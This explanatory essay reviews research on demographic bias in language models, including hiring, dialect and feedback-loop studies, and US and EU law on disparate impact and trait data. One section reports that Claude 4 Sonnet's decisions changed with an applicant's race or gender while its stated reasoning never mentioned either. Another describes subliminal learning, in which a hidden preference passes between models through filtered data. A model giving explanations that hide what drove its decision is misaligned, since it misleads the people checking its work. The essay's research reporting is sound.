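All the models in that study are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same paired tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored standard English higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Kondapally and colleagues measured the difference by dividing the average gap in ratings between paired tweets by the standard deviation of the gaps. By this measure, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The difference was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was, but below 0.2 for determination.

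The differences generally grew when the models received both versions at once, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare their texts directly, so an audit that tests one text at a time could underestimate these differences.

The researchers then trained the Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others. The results were also mixed when the model compared tweets side by side. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect depended on the wording.

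In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, and nine open models pairs of Wikipedia passages, one in a regional dialect such as Bavarian and the other in standard German. In one task, the model recommended one passage's writer to a stall hiring psychiatrists at an imaginary careers fair and the other's to a stall hiring farmworkers. The researchers scored each decision 1 if it fitted the stereotype and −1 if it went against it.

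GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on tasks like this one, which means it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education about 95% of the time. The task probably exaggerates the bias, because the model has to give the writers different jobs, and even a slight preference can produce the same choice every time. But the models reacted more strongly to dialect than to standard German with random errors.

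In most comparisons with a significant difference, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing a text written in it. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named African Americans, perhaps because developers have worked harder to prevent open racism than prejudice against regional dialects. So developers can't assume that today's models are fair whenever a prompt states someone's background.

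It is unclear whether the latest models still judge AAE speakers as GPT-4 did. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) suggests that recent models can recognise the dialect's features but overwhelmingly continue AAE conversations in mainstream American English. The experiment didn't ask the models to judge the speakers.

### Screening résumés with different names

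Researchers have tested how newer models screen résumés. Most use correspondence experiments, which economists first used to study human recruiters. The researcher creates two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a race or gender, and checks whether both get the same decision.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 would invite applicants for entry-level jobs to a phone interview. It measured the racial gap using 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

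GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large field experiment with US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and the other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

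In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They created eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked 11 models to rate them. The models generally rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than men and white applicants with the same qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that this would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps when an employer accepts only applicants with the top rating.

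### Why the experiments disagree

These gaps are small, but they can depend on details that researchers often leave out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that gaps in interview rates were close to zero when a simple prompt told models not to discriminate. When they kept the same instructions but added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, one model's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

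With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that the added details produced favoured Black applicants and women.

For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned either trait. To detect this kind of bias, an employer has to compare decisions between groups, because the reasons a model gives for a single decision can look neutral.

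The direction of the bias can also depend on the model's task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 résumés with different names, pronouns and descriptions of the applicant, but the same work history, education and skills. All five estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. This is consistent with the experiments in which models favored women for interviews, because a model that estimates a salary may be predicting what employers pay. Real pay gaps would then affect its estimate even if it rated the applicants equally.

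Part of the salary gap came from the descriptions, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested this on 300 résumés by keeping the descriptions the same and changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described it as a senior expert. Where the effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. Deleting names and pronouns would therefore leave much of the gap in place if men and women also describe themselves differently.

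*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that stereotypically masculine wording in job adverts lowered women's scores in tests of six open models. The main cause was a label in the prompt that stated the applicant's group, so removing the label would probably have helped.

### Screening without names

Gaebler and colleagues also tested what happens when an employer hides applicants' identities. They removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and references to husbands and wives from the teaching applications, and asked GPT-3.5 to rate the applications again. The share of each group that would advance, compared with the other groups, hardly changed.

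This result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 discriminated through proxies. The real applicants differed in experience and in how well they answered the interview questions, so their groups could have different success rates even under a fair system. But a simple classifier could predict race and gender almost as accurately from the redacted files as from the originals, so plenty of proxies remained. For example, an applicant's earlier jobs may suggest a gender, and interview transcripts may preserve a dialect.

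An audit that swaps the names on résumés can miss bias. If software deletes every name before the model reads a résumé, the swap will never change the decision, even if the model reacts to other signs of race. An employer could therefore pass the audit with a system that treats speakers of African American English worse. A better test would also change the remaining clues, such as the dialect of an interview answer.

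Karvonen and Marks added one line to otherwise anonymous résumés. The line listed membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in prestige as well as race, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

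Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' attempt to remove race and gender from the models' internal representations. They adapted the edit that removed gender from word vectors. For race, the direction u came from the average difference between representations of texts about Black and white people, again scaled to a length of 1. At every layer of the model, they changed each representation v to

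v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If one representation lies at 5 and another at −1, and the midpoint is 2, the formula moves both to 2. The original edit would have moved both to 0, which in early tests stopped some language models from giving valid answers.

The edit greatly reduced the college effect, even though the researchers had calculated the race direction from separate texts that didn't involve these colleges. This suggests that race was at least partly responsible for the effect. Across all tests, the edit usually reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

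An employer can make this edit only with access to the model's inner workings, which providers of commercial models usually don't give. It would also have to measure the gap again after every update, as with the occupation classifier.

### Tay and learning from users

Microsoft's Tay is an early example of a chatbot that picked up prejudice after its release. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Some of these repeated what users had told it to say. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users but didn't explain in detail how Tay learned, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was only repeating. The incident shows that users can quickly corrupt a public chatbot, but nobody measured whether Tay treated different groups of users differently.

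### How current assistants change

Most current assistants keep learning through new versions rather than by retraining themselves after each conversation. Developers collect conversations and ratings, use some of them in preference training, and release an updated model. This is slower but gives staff time to check the results.

The ratings can favour the largest group of users. Suppose 90% of ratings come from people who prefer one style of reply and 10% from people who prefer another. A reward model that can't distinguish the groups learns that the first style is preferred 90% of the time, and training shifts the assistant towards it. If the second group then uses the assistant less, it supplies fewer ratings for the next version, much as badly served users drop out of other services' data. This example shows how a gap between the groups could develop, but it isn't evidence that one has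 developed in any particular assistant.

Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. This memory doesn't change the model's internal settings, but it gives the model new inputs, which can include proxies for sensitive traits. Someone who leaves their name and college off a résumé may have mentioned both to the assistant months earlier.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests when it had different users' names. Another language model compared the answers and classified fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names as reflecting a harmful stereotype. That is reassuring about names, but a chatbot with a long memory may also store a user's dialect, religion and neighbourhood.

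The clearest measurements of change over time compare successive versions of a model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 favored white names, GPT-4o mini (2024) favored Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini (2026) had no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that preference training and similar methods first overcorrected the original bias and then became more precise. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that such training caused the gaps they found. Neither team tested its explanation, and the OpenAI models differ in many other ways.

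If this explanation is right, preference training has had a large effect on how models react to names, although it had little effect on how GPT-3.5 reacts to dialect. Developers know that researchers test names, so they have a reason to correct that bias. An employer can't assume that developers have corrected less familiar biases, and a test of last year's model may not even show which group this year's model favors.

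### Training on earlier models' output

Developers also train new models on text and images that earlier models produced, either deliberately or because such material is now common on the web. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how this affects different groups. They trained a model, used it to produce or label data, trained a second model on that data, and repeated this for many generations. Each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, and in some versions each image generator also learned from its predecessor's images.

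A model trained on an earlier model's outputs learns the earlier model's mistakes as if they were correct answers. Wyllie and colleagues found that this could reduce accuracy, make the models less fair and shrink the minority group's share of the data, even when the original dataset was unbiased.

A small error can greatly reduce a group's share of the data if it repeats with each generation. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the original images, and each generator reduces the group's share by a tenth relative to its training data. The share falls to 18% after one generation, 12% after five and 7% after ten. Each developer sees only a slight change from the previous dataset, so the total loss may go unnoticed.

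Wyllie and colleagues propose choosing the training data so that each group is properly represented. In this example, a developer could fill 20% of every training batch with images of the minority group, even after the group's share of the generated images had fallen to 12%. In their simulations, this kind of sampling made the models fairer than they were without it. It requires the developer to know or estimate each image's group. Sampling also can't bring back kinds of images that the generator no longer produces, so mixing in original data would probably help.

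*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. The researchers repeatedly trained models on artificial text based on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. Differences between groups grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was improving. The effect was strongest when the models kept training on their own output. A developer who checked only general quality could therefore have approved a model that had become less fair.

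### Preferences that pass through filtered data

Deleting every mention of race or gender from the artificial data before training the next model may not solve the problem. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that filtering can fail for other traits, in experiments on what they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic method. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, only on those numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats, even though the numbers never mention them.

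Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with a Qwen model. Other researchers reproduced it with Gemma 3. The effect generally occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same model, which suggests that the numbers don't contain hidden information that any model could learn from.

A toy model with two internal settings, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. The teacher and student are both copies of this model, with a and b starting at 0. Giving the teacher a liking for cats raises its b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then learns to copy that output. Ordinary training adjusts both settings equally, so the student's a and b each rise to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, though it trained only on numbers.

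Suppose a different student calculates its number output as a + c, where c has nothing to do with cats. It can match the teacher's numbers exactly by increasing both a and c to 0.5, while b stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if a student and teacher share a starting point, then under certain conditions one small step of training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data.

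Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original settings unchanged and training a small number of added ones. If that is right, student models trained in other ways may be unaffected. The OpenAI results are hard to interpret because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

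These experiments didn't show that demographic bias can pass from teacher to student in this way. A preference for cats is simple and easy to measure, while a reaction to dialect may depend on many parts of a model. A developer could test for such a transfer by comparing the student's responses to paired texts in two dialects before and after training. Searching the training data for biased language wouldn't be enough, because the data may transmit a preference without containing any trace of it that a person or a filter could recognise.

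## What the law says about removing traits and about systems that keep learning

Most of the remedies in these cases require someone to know which group people belong to, at least for long enough to measure a gap between groups. The law determines whether a developer has to measure that gap and whether it may use the protected trait to close it. In 2026, a US regulator removed one of the main legal reasons for lenders to look for such gaps, while the EU allowed more organisations to use data on traits such as ethnic origin to find and correct them.

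### The US credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age, religion and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. From 1977 it included an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact, which applied whether or not a lender intended to discriminate. A lender whose practice harmed one group more than others had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

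The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the regulation, abolished that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective July 21. Under the new wording, neutral criteria violate the Act only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

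The rule therefore covers proxies that people choose, but probably not proxies that an algorithm finds by itself. A lender that uses postcodes to avoid Black borrowers still breaks the law. In the two-district example, the developer used the district because it predicted recorded repayment, and the model approved 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Under the effects test, rejected applicants could have begun a claim with those figures. Now they would have to prove that the lender used the district in order to disadvantage them. The women the fintech platform seems to have overcharged would face the same difficulty, because the audit contains no evidence of intent.

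The legal consequences are less clear if a lender measures such a gap and keeps the model anyway. Knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it, but a plaintiff could present the lender's own figures as evidence, so a cautious lender might prefer not to have them. A few of the rule's supporters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may go on estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

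### The argument over the statute

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's motives, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act refers to consequences when it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. The CFPB concludes that earlier regulators took the effects test from congressional committee reports and ignored the text Congress passed.

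The CFPB also gives practical reasons. It says that fear of disparate-impact claims may lead lenders to take race into account or to drop policies that would give more people access to credit, and that such claims could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand lending. It also thinks that pressure to balance outcomes by race may conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

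Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report on the credit act cited *Griggs* as a guide. They also pointed to a section of the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court read in 2015 as covering disparate impact, although it has no wording about consequences. The CFPB answers that this section is closely linked to others that do indicate such liability, and that the credit act has nothing similar.

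The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, also argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts are unlikely to have misread the Act for 50 years while Congress amended it repeatedly and left the effects test alone. But the courts' support is weaker than this suggests, because the CFPB counts only two federal appeals courts that accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, neither with much analysis, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

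The CFPB is less convincing in its reply to critics who argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decisions. It said that neutral policies remain unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. But a model trained without a sensitive trait can reconstruct it even if no one intends it to, and the rule seems to offer no protection in that case.

The courts will ultimately decide what the law means, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on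 October 29. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

### Where disparate impact survives

The credit rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but as NCLC notes, borrowers can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. So a lender whose blind model produces unequal approvals could face a federal claim over mortgages but, on the CFPB's reading, not over car loans.

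In employment, disparate impact has a firmer basis, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The president can't repeal a statute but can decide how strictly the government enforces it. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, but they must gather the evidence and pay for the case without the agency's help.

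Many states have their own antidiscrimination laws. On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact claims remain lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new rights, but it warns companies that these states intend to keep enforcing existing ones. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley similarly advises lenders that state laws may still impose disparate-impact liability.

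Those state laws now face challenges too. New Jersey, which didn't join the guidance, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The argument is an example of Cofone's paradox of having to ignore a trait and consider it at the same time.

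### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

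Under EU law, neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires proof of intent, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an algorithm found the proxy. The EU's Court of Justice has treated some proxies as equivalent to the trait. For example, an employer that rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly by sex, since only women can become pregnant. For weaker proxies, such as a postcode or a choice of words, a claimant would normally have to argue indirect discrimination.

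EU rules against discrimination based on ethnic origin or sex apply to work and to many services, including loans. The rules on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation apply only to work, although national laws often go further.

### Using trait data against bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). It classes systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

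That is hard to do without knowing people's traits, but EU data-protection law generally forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI.

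An organisation may use special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. It must also pseudonymise the data, restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The organisations that gained this permission in 2026 have no duty to use it. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a developer can measure gaps between men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

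The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They also postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Hiring and credit systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The permission to use trait data already applies, so that providers can look for bias before they are required to.

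### The rule on feedback loops

The Act's rule on continued learning is among the postponed duties. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its provider to design it to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

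The rule clearly covers a hiring model that retrains itself on the people it helped to select. It is less clear whether it covers a new version that a provider trains in-house and releases as an update, which is how most language-model assistants change. Some of those updates may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition: a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance.

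Article 15 sets no maximum gap and doesn't require a particular remedy. A provider could probably comply by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, or by reweighting the data to account for earlier selections. US discrimination law has no separate duty of this kind, so a claimant generally has to wait until the loop produces a decision that a court can review.

### One hiring model in two legal systems

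Suppose a company chooses whom to interview using a model that isn't given applicants' ethnicity. The model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from ethnic group A (30%) and 72 of 400 from group B (18%). If applicants from both groups were equally likely to be selected, a gap of 12 percentage points or more would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

To prove disparate treatment in the United States, a rejected applicant from group B would need evidence that the company used ethnicity or deliberately chose a proxy for it. A disparate impact claim is more promising. B's selection rate is 60% of A's, well below the 80% that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb, and the applicant would have to show that the model caused this gap. The company would then have to show that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it succeeds, the applicant can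 win by identifying an equally useful but less harmful alternative that the company refuses to adopt.

The outcome of the second step could depend on the choice of label. If the model predicts managers' ratings and the managers underrate people from group B, accurate predictions don't show that the model predicts good work. The company would need a better measure of performance, just as the hospital needed a better measure of illness.

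In the EU, the applicant would claim indirect discrimination. Once the applicant presents facts that suggest it, such as the two selection rates, the company has to prove that the model is justified. Getting those facts may be the hardest part. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to the employer's information about the selection, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer.

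US and EU law both let the company measure the gap. US employers can ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, and they can keep the answers from the people and software making the selection. In the EU, the company can now rely on Article 4a even if it bought the model, provided it meets the article's conditions.

Both US and EU law limit how the company can correct the gap. The simplest correction would be a lower cut-off for group B, but Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In the EU, a separate cut-off would probably be direct discrimination. Member states may allow positive action to make up for disadvantages, but in cases about sex the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences. It has accepted preferring a woman over an equally qualified man only if the employer considers each candidate individually.

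Using the trait during development and leaving it out of individual decisions is safer. The company could train several blind models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict performance equally well. It could also replace a biased label or reweight the training data. Article 4a seems to have been written for such corrections, since it requires an organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which makes it hard to feed each new applicant's ethnicity into the model. In the United States, a company takes a greater legal risk if it changes the model because of the racial results after applicants have already gone through it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion test because white candidates had done better on it.

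### The dispute over collecting trait data

People who oppose collecting trait data argue that a list of people's ethnicity or religion can leak, and that a later owner or government can use it for a purpose nobody agreed to. In the Netherlands, German occupiers used detailed population registers to find Jews during the Second World War. An employer that holds trait data could also use it to discriminate. US credit law reflects this worry by barring most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race or sex.

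The argument for collecting sensitive data is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without some information about who belongs to them. The European Union calls detecting and correcting bias a matter of substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination and other harm, and the State Attorneys General recommend data collection as one way for organisations to ensure their policies are fair. Refusing to collect the data also protects people less than it seems to, because a company with good proxies can often infer the trait anyway, and it leaves the company without a reliable record for checking its own decisions.

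In a joint opinion on Article 4a in January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities accepted the use of sensitive data to counter bias. They wanted to keep the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. The final text kept the "strictly necessary" test.

A company can reduce the risk by asking fewer people. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the company in the example, with the same mix of groups and the same selection rates. If it asked a random 800 for their ethnicity and all of them answered, its estimate of the 12-point gap would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect the gap, and the other 9,200 people would disclose nothing. But the company could easily miss a gap of 4 points, and the estimate could be wrong if members of one group were less willing to answer.

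Two of the EU's safeguards also make checking for bias harder. Keeping the data from other parties limits what an independent auditor can examine. If a company deletes the data after correcting a model that keeps learning, it must collect new data to see whether the next update has brought the gap back.
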